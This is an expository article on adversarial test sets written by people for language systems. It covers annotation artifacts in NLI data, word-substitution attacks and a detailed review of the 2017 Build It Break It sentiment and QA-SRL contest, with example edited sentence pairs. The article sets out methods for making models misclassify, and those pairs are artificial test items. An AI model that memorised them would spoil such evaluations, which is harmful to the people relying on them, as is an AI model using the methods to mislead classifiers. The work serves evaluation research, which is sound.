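# Adversarial test sets written by people: breakers, builders and language benchmarks

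## Background: language benchmarks and attacks written by people

An adversarial test set is a collection of examples that people have written or edited, hoping a language system will get them wrong. Like an ordinary benchmark, it is a fixed set of questions with known answers that researchers use to score and compare systems, but ordinary benchmarks are usually meant to contain typical material. Some of the field's vocabulary comes from contests in which builders supply the systems and breakers write or edit the examples. The target model is the model that the writers try to fool.

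### Three tasks

Much of the work uses three tasks, all simple enough that a person can usually check an answer in seconds.

Sentiment classification is the task of deciding whether a text, usually a film review, is favourable or unfavourable. For example, "The acting is superb" is positive, and "This movie tried to be entertaining but failed" is negative. A system that only counted positive words might misclassify the second sentence because it contains "entertaining". Both sentences come from *Build It, Break It, The Language Edition*, the organisers' web page for a 2017 contest between builders and breakers.

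Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of labelling how two short texts, a premise and a hypothesis, are related. Bowman, Palomaki and colleagues (2020), in *New Protocols and Negative Results for Textual Entailment Data Collection*, define the label by what a reasonable reader would conclude from the premise. The label is entailment if the hypothesis must be true, contradiction if it must be false, and neutral if the premise does not settle the matter. In the Stanford NLP Group's *The Stanford Natural Language Inference (SNLI) Corpus*, "A soccer game with multiple males playing" entails "Some men are playing a sport". In another example, the premise describes an older and a younger man smiling, and the hypothesis describes two men laughing at cats on the floor. The label is neutral because the hypothesis could be true, but the premise does not mention cats. Labels are decided by vote,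 and even for this seemingly easy pair, one of the five people who judged it chose entailment.

In the third task, the system answers a question with a span, meaning an unbroken stretch of a given passage. For *SQuAD*, Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) paid crowd workers to write 107,785 questions on passages from 536 Wikipedia articles. One passage states that precipitation "falls under gravity". The question is "What causes precipitation to fall?" and the answer is "gravity". The system gets no list of options, so it has to choose from all the spans in the passage.

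### What a same-distribution test measures

Researchers normally get their test data by collecting one large set of examples and splitting it at random. Rajpurkar and colleagues, for example, put 80% of their articles into a training set, 10% into a development set for checking progress and 10% into a test set. Researchers who split data this way assume that training and test examples are independent draws from the same distribution ("iid", for independent and identically distributed). When that assumption holds, the test score is a fair estimate of the model's average accuracy on more text of the same kind, but of nothing else.

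Average accuracy hides failures on rare cases. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) uses a version of MultiNLI, a successor to SNLI that covers more genres of text. That version's training set has 206,175 examples, and only 1,521 of them (0.7%) are entailments containing "nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing". A model could get every such case wrong and, on a test set with the same mix, lose less than one percentage point of accuracy. These examples also have little influence on training, which adjusts a model to reduce its average error, because they contribute very little to that average.

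Ettinger, Rao and colleagues organised the 2017 contest and described it in *Towards Linguistically Generalizable NLP Systems* (2017). They wrote that systems learn to ignore negation, for example, because it is infrequent and ignoring it causes few errors. They contrasted this with young children, who make subtle distinctions that their experience of language hardly supports.

Language models still make mistakes with negation. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) asked eight recent models each question twice, once plainly and once with a negation such as "not" or "never" inserted. When a model had answered the plain version correctly, it gave the same answer to the negated version 37% to 71% of the time, depending on the model. For instance, it might answer "Madrid" when asked what is not the capital of Spain. The rate was 52% for GPT-5.6 Luna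 and 40% for Claude Sonnet 5. Hardly anyone asks such questions, so the rates are a poor guide to how often users would encounter the failure. For the same reason, an ordinary test set, which contains what people commonly write, would be slow to reveal it.

### Annotation artifacts

Rare constructions cause trouble because the data contain too few examples of them. Other patterns are too common in NLI data because of how people wrote the examples. For SNLI and MultiNLI, a crowd worker saw a premise and wrote three hypotheses, one for each label. The quickest way to write a contradiction is to deny something. For the soccer premise above, a worker in a hurry might write "The men have never played a sport." After enough workers have done this, "never" predicts the contradiction label, and a model can use it to answer correctly without reading the premise.

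Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, gave such patterns their name. An annotation artifact is a trace of the writing process that reveals the label without the reasoning that the task is meant to test. To find the telltale words they used pointwise mutual information, which compares how often a word and a label occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

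PMI(word, label) = log [ p(word, label) / ( p(word) × p(label) ) ]

A word unrelated to a label scores zero, and a positive score means that the two appear together more often than expected by chance. The words "nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing" were among the strongest signs of contradiction.

Bowman and colleagues repeated the MultiNLI procedure with professional annotators and collected 8,500 examples. The word "never" appeared in 255 hypotheses, and 231 of those were contradictions. Without an artifact, about a third would have been. In a sample of the same size from MultiNLI, the count was 75 out of 90. Trained people with regular feedback fell into the same habit as crowd workers, so carelessness among crowd workers is not the whole explanation.

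The other labels also have characteristic wording. Writers of entailments replace "dog" with "animal", and writers of neutral hypotheses add a purpose not mentioned in the premise. Some of these patterns probably came from the instructions. The example entailment in the SNLI guidelines was "There are animals outdoors", and both "animal" and "outdoors" later ranked among the words most typical of that label.

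Gururangan and colleagues trained fastText, a simple classifier that treats a sentence as a bag of words and word pairs, on the hypotheses alone, so it could not infer anything from the premises. It still chose the right label for 67% of the SNLI test set and about 53% of MultiNLI, compared with 34% to 35% for always guessing the most common label.

They then split the test sets into examples that this classifier got right ("easy") and wrong ("hard"), and ran three then-current full NLI models on each part. The best scored 93.4% on the easy part of SNLI and 72.7% on the hard part. Mislabelled and ambiguous examples would tend to end up in the hard part, which may explain some of the gap. Still, a drop of twenty points is hard to reconcile with the idea that its overall score of 86.5% measured inference.

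A random split can't expose these shortcuts. The same people wrote the training and test examples under the same instructions, so the shortcuts work equally well on both. Deleting the easy examples doesn't help much either, because removing every contradiction that contains "no" makes "no" a sign of the other two labels. Gururangan and colleagues suggested changing how people write the examples, perhaps with an adversarial system that flags those built on an overused trick.

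### People and programs as attackers

Many programs also attack language models, usually by substituting words. The program takes a sentence that the target model classifies correctly, lists possible replacements for each word, and swaps words one after another until the model's answer changes. Filters are meant to remove swaps that break the grammar or change the meaning. If the new sentence means the same as the original, the original label still applies and the model's new answer is wrong.

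The argument holds only if the substituted word keeps the original meaning, and often it doesn't. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, attribute this to the source of the candidate words. One popular attack, PWWS, takes synonyms from the dictionary database WordNet without separating a word's different senses. "Recommend" can mean to praise or to push for something, so the candidates for "I highly recommend it" include "urge". Chiang and Lee checked 26,600 swaps by this attack and found that only about 20% matched the sense of the original word, while 75% belonged to a different sense.

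Other attacks use a language model to replace a word with one that fits the context, but the new word may not mean the same thing. *Towards Stronger Adversarial Baselines Through Human-AI Collaboration* (You and Lowd, 2022) shows such an attack on a review whose verdict is "that's a bad sign". The attack changed "bad" to "good" and met its goal when the model under attack switched its label from negative to positive. It is unclear whether the altered review is still negative, so it makes little sense to call the new label an error.

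Chiang and Lee relied on software to decide which sense a word had, so their percentages are approximate, but human ratings support the same conclusion. For *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (2021), crowd workers rated swaps from several attacks, and for every attack they tended to disagree that the meaning had been preserved. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020), Morris, Lifland and colleagues used human ratings to decide how strict the filters should be. The stricter filters cut the attacks' success rate by more than 70 percentage points, which means that most of the models' apparent weakness had come from sentences that people would not accept as equivalent.

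A human attacker knows what a sentence means and can change the meaning on purpose, supplying a new label to match, but works more slowly than a program. A pilot study by You and Lowd produced 532 adversarial examples. The human-written ones were rated higher for grammar and plausibility, but people working without help from a program flipped the model's answer less often. You and Lowd served as both the test subjects and the judges, so these results are only suggestive. Attacks can also combine human and automated work. Two of the four teams that attacked sentiment systems in the 2017 contest generated their edits by program and had people check or select the results.

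### From software security to language

The contest format came from computer security. *Build It, Break It, Fix It* (Ruef, Hicks and colleagues, 2016) describes three contests that its authors ran in 2015 with 116 teams. Teams first wrote a program to a published specification, such as a tamper-proof log for an art gallery or bank software that communicates with a cash machine. Other teams, the breakers, then read the source code and submitted test cases that exposed faults. A security hole earned four times as many points as an ordinary bug. The builders then repaired their programs. If one repair fixed several failing tests, those tests counted as a single fault, and the teams that had found it shared the points. This gave breakers a reason to look for faults that others would miss.

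The organisers could run the contests with very few staff because they had an oracle, a reference program that behaves correctly. A test case for an ordinary bug counted only if the oracle passed the test and the program under attack failed it. In one contest, checks against the oracle automatically rejected 15,314 of 24,796 submissions. Language has no such oracle, so when a breaker claims that an edited review is now positive and the model labels it negative, only other people can judge which label is right, and they may disagree.

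At a workshop on representation learning during the 2016 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, Chris Dyer said that he could defeat any linguistically naive model with an example he wrote himself. According to the organisers, most of the panel agreed rather casually. Ettinger and colleagues credit Dyer's remark with leading to their workshop and the 2017 contest, which applied the format to language, keeping the building and breaking phases but leaving out the repairs. The remark alone proves little, because even a very good system can fail on one example. Failures become informative when they follow a pattern that someone can name and test again.

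### Three choices in setting up an attack

Anyone who organises people to attack a language model has to settle three matters, and settling one leaves the other two open.

The writer may edit an existing text or write a new one. The 2017 breakers had to pick a supplied sentence and change it slightly, so that a failure could be traced to the changed words. Ettinger and colleagues suggested that later contests might also let breakers write both sentences, which would let them target a wider range of constructions. In NLI, the worker always receives a premise, and either writes a hypothesis from scratch or edits a supplied one. Bowman and colleagues tried both methods.

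People writing adversarial examples may or may not see the target model's answers as they work. With a model in the loop, the writer enters a draft, sees the model's answer and tries again. The 2017 breakers could study the systems' predictions on a separate set of sentences, but had to guess how the systems would respond to their own edits. Immediate feedback makes failures easier to find, but it also ties the examples more closely to the quirks of one model.

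The organisers may keep the target model fixed or retrain it between rounds on the examples people have just written. If the model is fixed, writers can reuse a trick for as long as it works. Retraining, as in Adversarial NLI, can stop a trick from working, so that writers have to find another.

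## The 2017 Build It Break It contest, round by round

Ettinger and colleagues ran the contest in the spring of 2017. Builders first trained their systems. Breakers then edited sentences in ways they expected would make those systems fail, and the builders ran the same systems on the breakers' sentences. Teams could enter sentiment classification of film reviews or a question-answering task called QA-SRL. Nearly everyone chose sentiment, and the published results cover only that task.

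### Building

The organisers began by giving builders 6,921 labelled sentences from Rotten Tomatoes reviews. These came from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, where every sentence has a score between 0 (negative) and 1 (positive). The organisers labelled sentences below 0.4 negative and those above 0.6 positive, and dropped the ones in between. The Treebank also has scores for the phrases inside each sentence, so builders could train on 166,738 phrases as well, or use their own data instead.

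Towards the end of the round, builders received 500 new, unlabelled review sentences and sent back their systems' predictions. The organisers passed these predictions to the breakers, who could search them for weaknesses. According to the timetable on the organisers' *Build It, Break It* page, the breakers got the predictions on 8 May and had until 15 May to submit their own examples.

They had no access beyond that week of study. The organisers considered collecting the builders' code but decided to let each team run its own system and submit only the output.

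### Editing a review

Breakers worked from a new pool of review sentences. Ettinger and colleagues give its size as 500, while two of the breaker teams give 521. For each minimal pair, a breaker picked a sentence from the pool and paired it with a slightly changed version. The breaker then labelled both sentences and could add a short rationale for the change. The organisers insisted on supplied sentences to keep the test close to the systems' training text and give the systems a reasonable chance of success.

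An edit could reverse the sentiment or preserve it. One example in the instructions changes "Every actor in this movie is horrible" to "Every actor in this movie is wonderful", which flips the label. The organisers warned that this might not be a great pair, because even a crude system would probably classify both sentences correctly. They preferred changing "I love this movie!" to "I'm mad for this movie!" Both sentences are positive, but a system that has learned to treat "mad" as negative will probably misclassify the second.

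According to Ettinger and colleagues, a system must get one sentence in a useful pair right and the other wrong, and the difference between the sentences must be specific enough to identify the cause of the failure. The "mad" pair meets the second requirement fairly well, since its sentences differ only in how they express enthusiasm. The organisers advised breakers to ask what they could conclude about a system's grasp of language if it handled one sentence but not the other.

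Only the requirement of one right and one wrong answer counted towards the score. The organisers could check this automatically by comparing predictions with labels. A person has to judge whether a difference is specific enough, and the contest had no stage for this.

### QA-SRL

The other task came from semantic role labelling, which means working out who did what to whom, when and where. Linguists had usually marked these roles with technical labels, and the annotation guides for the two best-known schemes, PropBank and FrameNet, run to 89 and 119 pages. *Question-Answer Driven Semantic Role Labeling* (He, Lewis and Zettlemoyer, 2015) replaced the labels with everyday questions and cut the instructions to five pages. For each verb in a sentence, an annotator writes questions such as "Who finished something?" and answers them with words from the sentence. A seven-slot template keeps the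 questions uniform. Only the question word and the verb are required, and the other slots hold items such as an auxiliary verb, a preposition or a placeholder like "someone".

He and colleagues hired ten part-time workers with no linguistic training, who annotated nearly 8,000 verbs in more than 3,000 sentences. On the news text that PropBank's experts had also annotated, 86% of the experts' relations matched exactly one of the workers' question-answer pairs. QA-SRL was attractive for a contest because it tests a demanding linguistic skill and anyone who reads English can check the answers.

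In the contest, a system received a sentence, one of its verbs and a question about that verb, and had to return the span that answers the question. The organisers' example begins "UCD finished the 2006 championship as Dublin champions, by beating St Vincents", with the question "Who beat someone?" and the answer "UCD". Breakers could change the sentence, and the answer if necessary, but not the question. The sample edit replaces "by beating" with "when they beat". The answer is still "UCD", but "they" now comes directly before the verb, and the organisers expected that a system might return it.

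The answer also had to remain in the sentence. A breaker could not shorten "Terry fed Parker" to "Parker was fed" and keep the question "Who fed Parker?", because no system could then find the answer, "Terry".

The UCD example has its own weakness. He et al. let a question have several answers, and their annotators often gave both a noun and the pronoun that refers to it, as in "Gorbachev/he". They listed leaving out the pronoun as an occasional annotator mistake. By that standard "they" is an acceptable answer to "Who beat someone?", but the contest's example penalises a system that returns it.

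The organisers prepared 814 items for the builders' predictions and another 814 for breakers to edit. No outside team built a system, so the organisers supplied one. It took words close to the verb in the sentence's grammatical structure as candidate answers and chose among them using logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier. One team of breakers, five people from the University of Massachusetts Amherst, tried to make it fail with edits such as adding "neither/nor" constructions and extra dates. Ettinger and colleagues considered participation too low to discuss the results.

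Researchers have kept using QA-SRL since the contest. FitzGerald, Michael and colleagues (2018) released more than 250,000 question-answer pairs for over 64,000 sentences in *Large-Scale QA-SRL Parsing*. Work on QA-SRL was limited to English until *Effective QA-driven Annotation of Predicate-Argument Relations Across Languages* (2026) extended it to other languages. Researchers also use it to study what language models learn about roles from predicting text alone. *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) compares models whose weights could all be adjusted to the task with models whose weights stayed frozen, apart from a small added layer that picks out the answer.

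### Judging the pairs

Once the breakers had finished, the organisers pooled all their sentences, shuffled them and sent them to the builders. Shuffling separated the two sentences in each pair, which made it harder for builders to treat them as a pair. The builders had to run their systems without changes and return the predictions, which the organisers compared with the breakers' labels.

A system breaks on a pair when it gets exactly one of the two sentences right, whether that is the original or the edited version.

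A pair does not count if the system gets both sentences wrong, because the contest was meant to locate the boundaries of what a system can do. When a system handles "I love this movie!" but fails on "I'm mad for this movie!", the boundary lies somewhere between the two. When it fails on both, the original was already too hard for it, and the edit adds no information. The rule also keeps breakers from scoring easily by choosing a baffling sentence and changing a word at random.

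### Scoring the builders

The organisers ranked builders in two ways. One was the share of pairs on which the system broke, where lower is better. The other was the system's average F1 over all the sentences, original and edited, where higher is better. F1 combines precision (how often the system is right when it assigns a label) with recall (how many of the sentences that deserve the label it finds):

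F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The share of breaks would be a poor measure on its own, because a system can improve it by getting both sentences in a pair wrong instead of one. Suppose two systems are tested on 100 pairs. The first gets both sentences right in 50 pairs and one right in the other 50, so it answers 150 of the 200 sentences correctly and breaks on 50% of the pairs. The second gets one sentence right in 40 pairs and none in the other 60, so it answers only 40 sentences correctly but breaks on 40% of the pairs. The second system ranks higher by share of breaks, but F1 shows the difference in how well the two systems classify sentences.

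### Scoring the breakers

A breaker earned more for defeating a strong system than a weak one. Ettinger and colleagues give this formula for breaker *j* against *N* systems:

score(j) = (1/N) × Σ accuracy(i) × [ breaks(i, j) / size(j) ]

Here accuracy(i) is the share of development sentences that system *i* labelled correctly, breaks(i, j) is the number of breaker *j*'s examples that broke system *i*, and size(j) is the number of examples breaker *j* submitted. The sum is over all systems.

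Suppose a breaker submits 100 pairs against two hypothetical systems. System A has a development accuracy of 90% and breaks on 40 pairs, which contributes 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36. System B has an accuracy of 60% and breaks on 60 pairs, which also contributes 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, so 40 breaks against the more accurate system count as much as 60 against the other. The breaker's score is the mean, 0.36, or 36 on the contest's scale of 0 to 100.

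The organisers seem to have used a different weight in practice. *BIBI System Description* (Li, Cohn and Baldwin, 2017) and *Breaking NLP* (Mahler, Cheung and colleagues, 2017), in which two breaker teams describe their entries, both give the weight as the system's F1 on the original sentences. Li and colleagues list an average F1 for each breaker, ranging from 0.75 to 0.84. Development accuracy could not vary in this way, because it does not depend on the breaker. Weighting by F1 on the originals also lowers the score of a breaker who picks sentences on which the systems already do poorly.

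The formula divides by the number of examples submitted, so it rewards a high success rate, not volume. A breaker who doubted a pair was therefore better off leaving it out. In the software contest, Ruef and colleagues instead added up points for each defect, so every additional find could help a team.

### The sentiment results

Six systems took part, but only three came from outside teams. In *Strawman*, Cho (2017) set out to build the most naive baseline possible. The system averages the output of five small networks that treat a sentence as an unordered collection of words and word pairs. Each network trained in 10 to 20 minutes on a laptop. Li and colleagues at the University of Melbourne entered two convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which detect informative patterns in windows of three to five words. One was trained on labelled phrases and the other on whole sentences.

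The organisers added two published networks and a simple classifier based on sequences of up to three words. The networks were the Dynamic CNN, another kind of CNN, and the Recursive Neural Tensor Network (RNTN), which combines words step by step along the grammatical structure of the sentence.

| System | Average F1 | Published share of test cases broken |
|---|---|---|
| Strawman | 0.528 | 25.43% |
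| Phrase-based CNN | 0.518 | 24.39% |
| Bag-of-n-grams | 0.510 | 24.74% |
| Sentence-based CNN | 0.490 | 28.57% |
| Dynamic CNN | 0.483 | 25.09% |
| RNTN | 0.457 | 25.96% |

All of these F1 scores are poor. Flipping a coin gives an F1 of about 0.5 if the two labels are equally common. The systems averaged between 0.75 and 0.84 on the original sentences alone, depending on the breaker, so the low scores must come mostly from the edited sentences.

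The systems are also hard to tell apart. Strawman came first on F1, ahead of two networks designed to capture much more of a sentence's structure, but only fourth on the share of breaks. Cho noted that only six test cases separated it from the leader on that measure. Ettinger and colleagues found that the systems tended to break on the same pairs, so the six systems provided far fewer than six independent tests. All of them predate the large pretrained language models that now dominate the field, and their scores are only of historical interest.

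The RNTN had the lowest F1, yet it broke less often than any other system on the pairs from Ohio State University. Mahler and colleagues, who wrote those pairs, suspected that this was often because the RNTN got both members of a pair wrong. The RNTN and the Dynamic CNN sometimes answered "neutral", which was not one of the contest's labels and was therefore always wrong. A system that answered "neutral" for both members of a pair avoided a break.

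Among the breakers, the team from Utrecht University won with a score of 31.17, followed by Ohio State with 28.66, Melbourne with 19.28 and VTeX, a company in Vilnius, with 7.48. The top two teams edited their sentences by hand, while the other two used programs.

Melbourne's program learned which words mattered most to the team's own sentence-based CNN and then looked for substitutes. The team threw out pairs that were garbled, ambiguous or unlikely to fool other systems, leaving 42 pairs from a pool of 521 sentences. VTeX trained a network to reproduce review sentences, then retrained copies of it on only positive or only negative ones, hoping these would push a sentence towards one sentiment or the other. Half of the output contained gaps where the network failed to produce a word, and many other sentences were unchanged. The team picked 100 by hand from about 150 that had changed.

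### A missing factor of two

Ohio State's official score of 28.66 is hard to reconcile with the other reported results. Mahler and colleagues submitted 99 pairs and reported that, on average, 72.6% of them broke a given system. A score is roughly the share of breaks multiplied by the strength of the systems, so these figures imply a strength of about 0.39, which is worse than guessing. But Li and colleagues put the systems' average F1 on Ohio State's original sentences at 0.79, which should have produced a score of about 57, twice the published figure.

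The organisers probably counted broken pairs but divided by the number of sentences. Every pair has two sentences, so this would halve each rate. Ohio State's 72.6% would become 36.3%, and 36.3 × 0.79 is 28.7.

This is an inference, since neither the organisers nor the teams describe such a step, but the published percentages strongly support it. Li and colleagues list a rate of 34.84% for the Dynamic CNN against Ohio State. No whole number of pairs out of 99 gives that figure, since 34 pairs would be 34.34% and 35 would be 35.35%. However, 69 out of 198 sentences is 34.848%, which becomes 34.84% when truncated. Similarly, Melbourne's 42 pairs broke the sentence-based CNN at a listed rate of 39.28%, which would require 16.5 pairs but matches 33 out of 84 sentences.

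The same method gives 49 pairs for Utrecht's set and 97 for VTeX's. The Utrecht figure agrees with a remark by Mahler and colleagues that the winning team wrote only half of the 100 pairs requested. VTeX's 97 is slightly below the 100 it described. The four sets add up to 287 pairs, or 574 sentences, and with that total all six percentages in the table above correspond to whole numbers of breaks. The total also fits Cho's remark equating six cases with about one percentage point, since six is 1.0% of 574 but 2.1% of 287. Readers can check the totals against the pairs that the organisers released.

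The corrected rates, averaged over the six systems, are as follows.

| Breaker team | Pairs | Rate as published | Share of pairs that broke a system | Official score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utrecht | 49 | 37.2% | 74.5% | 31.17 |
| Ohio State | 99 | 36.3% | 72.6% | 28.66 |
| Melbourne | 42 | 25.6% | 51.2% | 19.28 |
| VTeX | 97 | 9.1% | 18.2% | 7.48 |

The correction doubles every rate, so the ranking stays the same, but the systems look much more fragile. The phrase-based CNN did best, breaking on 140 of the 287 pairs (49%), and the sentence-based CNN did worst, breaking on 164 (57%). The published rates range from 24% to 29%, on a scale where the highest possible value was 50%. Li and colleagues found it encouraging that each system could handle more than half of the breakers' examples. On the corrected count, four of the six systems broke on more than half of the pairs, and this count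 excludes the pairs they got entirely wrong.

By the corrected figures, about three quarters of the handwritten pairs broke a typical system, compared with about half of Melbourne's and fewer than a fifth of VTeX's. One system raised Melbourne's average considerably. Melbourne's pairs broke the sentence-based CNN, which its program had been trained against, 33 times out of 42, but broke each of the other systems only 17 to 23 times. The comparison is weak evidence about people and programs in general, because there were only two teams of each kind and the teams chose their own sets.

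### What the organisers would change

Ettinger and colleagues found some of the breakers' labels questionable. They had collected additional labels from crowd workers so teams could look for large disagreements, but used the breakers' own labels for scoring. This gave breakers an unintended advantage, because if a breaker mislabels the edited sentence, a system that judges both sentences correctly will appear to fail on one, and the breaker gets the credit.

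Honest breakers could run into this too, because the sentiment of a review is often unclear. In *Breaking Sentiment Analysis of Movie Reviews* (Staliūnaitė and Bonfil, 2017), the winning team said it asked whether a comment would make them watch the film and whether it would probably accompany a five-star rating. They accepted that other people might judge some sentences differently. Ohio State labelled "This is not one of the worst movies of the year" as negative, though many readers would take it as faint praise. The organisers proposed having outsiders validate the labels, perhaps only those that a builder or another breaker had contested, to save time and money. Later scoring methods counted wrong labels against the attacker.

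Some edits were also too large. The organisers had said on their web page that they were using "minimal pair" more loosely than linguists do, and some breakers used that freedom to make large changes. The Ohio State team changed "a grim excuse for a romantic comedy" to "a grimly compelling horror film" to test whether systems knew that grimness suits a horror film better than a romantic comedy. But the edit also replaced "excuse" with "compelling", so a system could get the new sentence right by noticing a word of praise, without knowing anything about genres. Ettinger and colleagues recommended a concrete definition of a minimal pair and an outside review of submissions.

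Builders were harder to attract than breakers. The organisers suspected that people were reluctant to hand over their work for others to break, and suggested letting them enter anonymously. The schedule was also an obstacle, because builders had to run their systems and submit predictions twice within a few weeks. A longer timetable would help, and adding a breaking round to a contest that already has builders might too. One of the two outside building teams entered a deliberately naive system, so it had little reason to be embarrassed by the system's weaknesses.

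The organisers' idea of letting breakers write both sentences, as long as they were on the same subject, would have helped Mahler and colleagues at Ohio State, who had struggled to find 100 sentences worth editing. Many of their ideas depended on a particular construction or idiom, and the pool of 521 sentences contained too few examples of each to establish reliably whether a system could handle it. They asked for a larger pool. They also worried that their edited sentences might no longer sound like real reviews, because unnatural or out-of-place text probably breaks systems more easily, and they had no way to measure this. A breaker who writes both sentences can produce as many examples of a construction as the test needs, but no longer has a real review to start from.

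## How breakers edit a sentence and what a break shows

Mahler and colleagues at Ohio State grouped their edits by what a reader must know to follow them: word form and syntax, semantics, pragmatics, or facts about the world. The table shows two of their most effective pairs from each group. The last column gives how many of the six systems misjudged the edited sentence.

| Kind of edit | Original | Edited | Systems wrong on the edit |
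|---|---|---|---|
| Word form and syntax | "A remarkably convincing examination of heroism" | "A remarkably unconvincing examination of heroism" | 4 |
| Word form and syntax | "made me laugh harder than any movie I've seen this year" | "made me laugh less than any movie I've seen this year" | 6 |
| Semantics | "just too dumb to make the grade" | "just dumb enough to make the grade" | 5 |
| Semantics | "they took every cliche in there" | "they avoided every cliche in there" | 6 |
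| Pragmatics | Russell is terrific as coach Herb Brooks. | Russell is "terrific" as coach Herb Brooks. | 6 |
| Pragmatics | "I think it's a sweet film." | "I think it's a film." | 5 |
| World knowledge | "As pretty and light as a feather on the wind." | "As pretty and light as a brick on the wind." | 5 |
| World knowledge | "An inspiring story for teens and up." | "An inspiring story for racists." | 6 |

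### Four kinds of edit

Edits to word form and syntax add or remove a negation, or alter a comparison. Two systems handled "unconvincing", but none handled "laugh less". Li and colleagues found a similar pattern in the errors of their own networks, which were fairly robust to an added "not" or "un-" but tended to miss a change from "more than" to "less than". A network can learn that "unconvincing" is unfavourable by itself, but it can't learn the same about "less", because whether less is good or bad depends on what there is less of. Li and colleagues had expected the two more structure-sensitive networks, the RNTN and the Dynamic CNN, to do better here, but they didn't.

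Semantic edits change the conditions under which a sentence is true, usually without simply negating it. For example, a "too dumb" film falls short of a standard that a "dumb enough" film meets. Another edit adds "Many have told me this is" before the praise "An exceptional science fiction film" and "but I simply can't see why" after it, so that the reviewer reports other people's opinion without endorsing it.

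Pragmatic edits rely on what readers infer from the way someone chooses to speak. The philosopher Paul Grice argued that listeners expect a speaker to say enough and stay relevant, and look for a reason when the speaker doesn't. "I think it's a film" gives so little information that readers assume the reviewer had nothing good to add. The team also changed "The performances are uniformly superb" to "The marketing was uniformly superb", which is damning because readers don't usually go to a film review to learn about the marketing. In other pairs, they swapped the two halves of a sentence joined by "but", since readers tend to take the second half as the verdict.

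The world-knowledge edits require the reader to know facts that aren't in the text, for example, that bricks are heavy or that recommending something to racists is not a compliment.

These groups overlap. Mahler and colleagues acknowledged that nearly all their edits were partly semantic and that their world-knowledge edits were arguably pragmatic. They classed a change of film genre as semantic, although it could equally have been classed as world knowledge.

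### Which edits worked

Pragmatic edits broke the systems most often and world-knowledge edits least often. Mahler and colleagues did not test these differences for statistical significance. All six systems had judged the same sentences, so the results were not independent, and the team was unsure whether its examples represented the hard cases that occur naturally. The groups are also loosely defined, so moving a few pairs from one to another could change the ranking.

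Of the 99 pairs, 72 broke more than half of the systems. The other 27 were 8 pairs that swapped one expression of sentiment for another, 7 that relied on world knowledge, and all 12 pairs whose edits left the sentiment unchanged. One of those 12 turned "Big on slogans, but low on personality" into "Low on personality, but big on slogans" and broke no system. Mahler and colleagues suspected that such edits left too many of the original sentiment words in place. A system that labels "low on personality" as negative will get both versions right even if it doesn't account for "but".

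The contest's definition of a break made this outcome likely. With two labels, a system breaks on a sentiment-reversing pair whenever it gives both sentences the same answer, and on a pair that keeps its sentiment only if its answers differ. A system whose answer never changed after a small edit would break on all 87 of Ohio State's sentiment-reversing pairs and on none of the other 12. The actual results were close to this, with 72 of the 87 breaking most of the systems and none of the 12 doing so. A high break rate on sentiment-reversing edits therefore shows that the systems' answers seldom changed, whatever the edits were meant to test.

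An edit that preserves a sentence's sentiment can still break a system if it introduces a word with the opposite sentiment. The team from Utrecht University changed "emotional power" to "emotional pain" in a sentence praising a director. Both versions are favourable, but Strawman and the bag-of-n-grams classifier switched their predictions to "negative". Ettinger and colleagues had expected systems that rely on individual words and short phrases to make this kind of mistake.

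### Three other ways of finding edits

Staliūnaitė and Bonfil, the Utrecht team, had most success with words that convey a judgement without being positive or negative themselves, such as "hardly", "barely", "supposedly" and "finally". One review called *Munich* "more measured and classy" than Spielberg's action films. When the team inserted "hardly" before "more", only about half of the systems labelled the sentence negative. In another pair, "is a gorgeous and well-acted adaptation" became "could have been a gorgeous and well-acted adaptation". Almost all the systems classified the original correctly but missed the criticism implied in the edited version. The team also turned "An exceptional science fiction film", a review that Ohio State had also used, into a doubtful question. Many systems still classified it as positive.

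Utrecht's name swaps were less effective. The team replaced "Shakespearean" with "EL James-ian", and Beckett and Dostoyevsky with "Paulo Coelho quotes", but only a few systems failed to label the edited sentence as negative. Systems from 2017 are unlikely to have had much information about Coelho's literary reputation. Li and colleagues found that their sentence-based CNN had learned to treat some names of people and places as signs of sentiment because of the reviews they happened to appear in. Such a system could label the edited sentence correctly just because the admired names were gone.

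Li and colleagues used a program that learned, over many rounds, which words a CNN depended on. In each round, the program went through a sentence and decided whether to remove or keep each word. It then received a reward based on how much the removals had changed the CNN's loss, a measure of how far the network's output is from the correct label, and a penalty for every word removed.

The program then tried WordNet synonyms for those words, looking for ones that would push the CNN towards the wrong label. It also tried antonyms that the CNN might fail to recognise, which would change the correct label but not the CNN's output. The team then checked the results by hand and tried to remove sentences such as "I don't like this lovely movie", which is grammatical but could be a contradiction or a joke.

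The program chose words for their effect on a network, so its edits weren't based on a linguistic hypothesis. One edit replaced "unexpected delight" with "thrill" in a sentence of praise, which changed Strawman's answer from positive to negative. A linguist would probably not have thought of this edit, since "thrill" looks obviously positive. But someone has to work out afterwards why such an edit succeeded. When Li and colleagues examined the broken pairs, they found that phrases combining opposite sentiments often worked, such as "if you love to waste your time". So did idioms such as "on the rocks", which is negative even though "rock" appears mostly in favourable reviews.

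The question-answering task needed different edits, because a breaker could leave the answer alone and add something the system might confuse with it. Anderson, Blodgett and colleagues (2017), the team from the University of Massachusetts Amherst, added dates and times, joined extra items with "and", changed prepositions, shifted the senses of words and moved words further apart. A "when" question is easy if the sentence contains only one date, but if there are two, the system has to work out which one belongs to the verb.

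Some of these edits would have tested the design of the organisers' system more than its grasp of language. The system searched for answers only close to the verb in the grammatical structure, so it could not find any that were further away, whatever it had learned. A long aside between a subject and its verb adds many words without moving the two apart in that structure, so this system might have handled it easily. The same aside might have been much harder for a system that read the words strictly in order.

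### From a break to a cause

Ettinger and colleagues singled out one pair of sentences from Ohio State as narrow enough that a break could point to a specific ability the systems lacked. The original review describes a "bizarre (and sometimes repulsive) exercise" that is "a little too willing to swoon in its own weird embrace". The breakers replaced "a little too willing" with "just willing enough" and labelled the result positive. All six systems broke on the pair, and Ettinger and colleagues concluded that they could not infer the positive effect of "just … enough" in a negative context.

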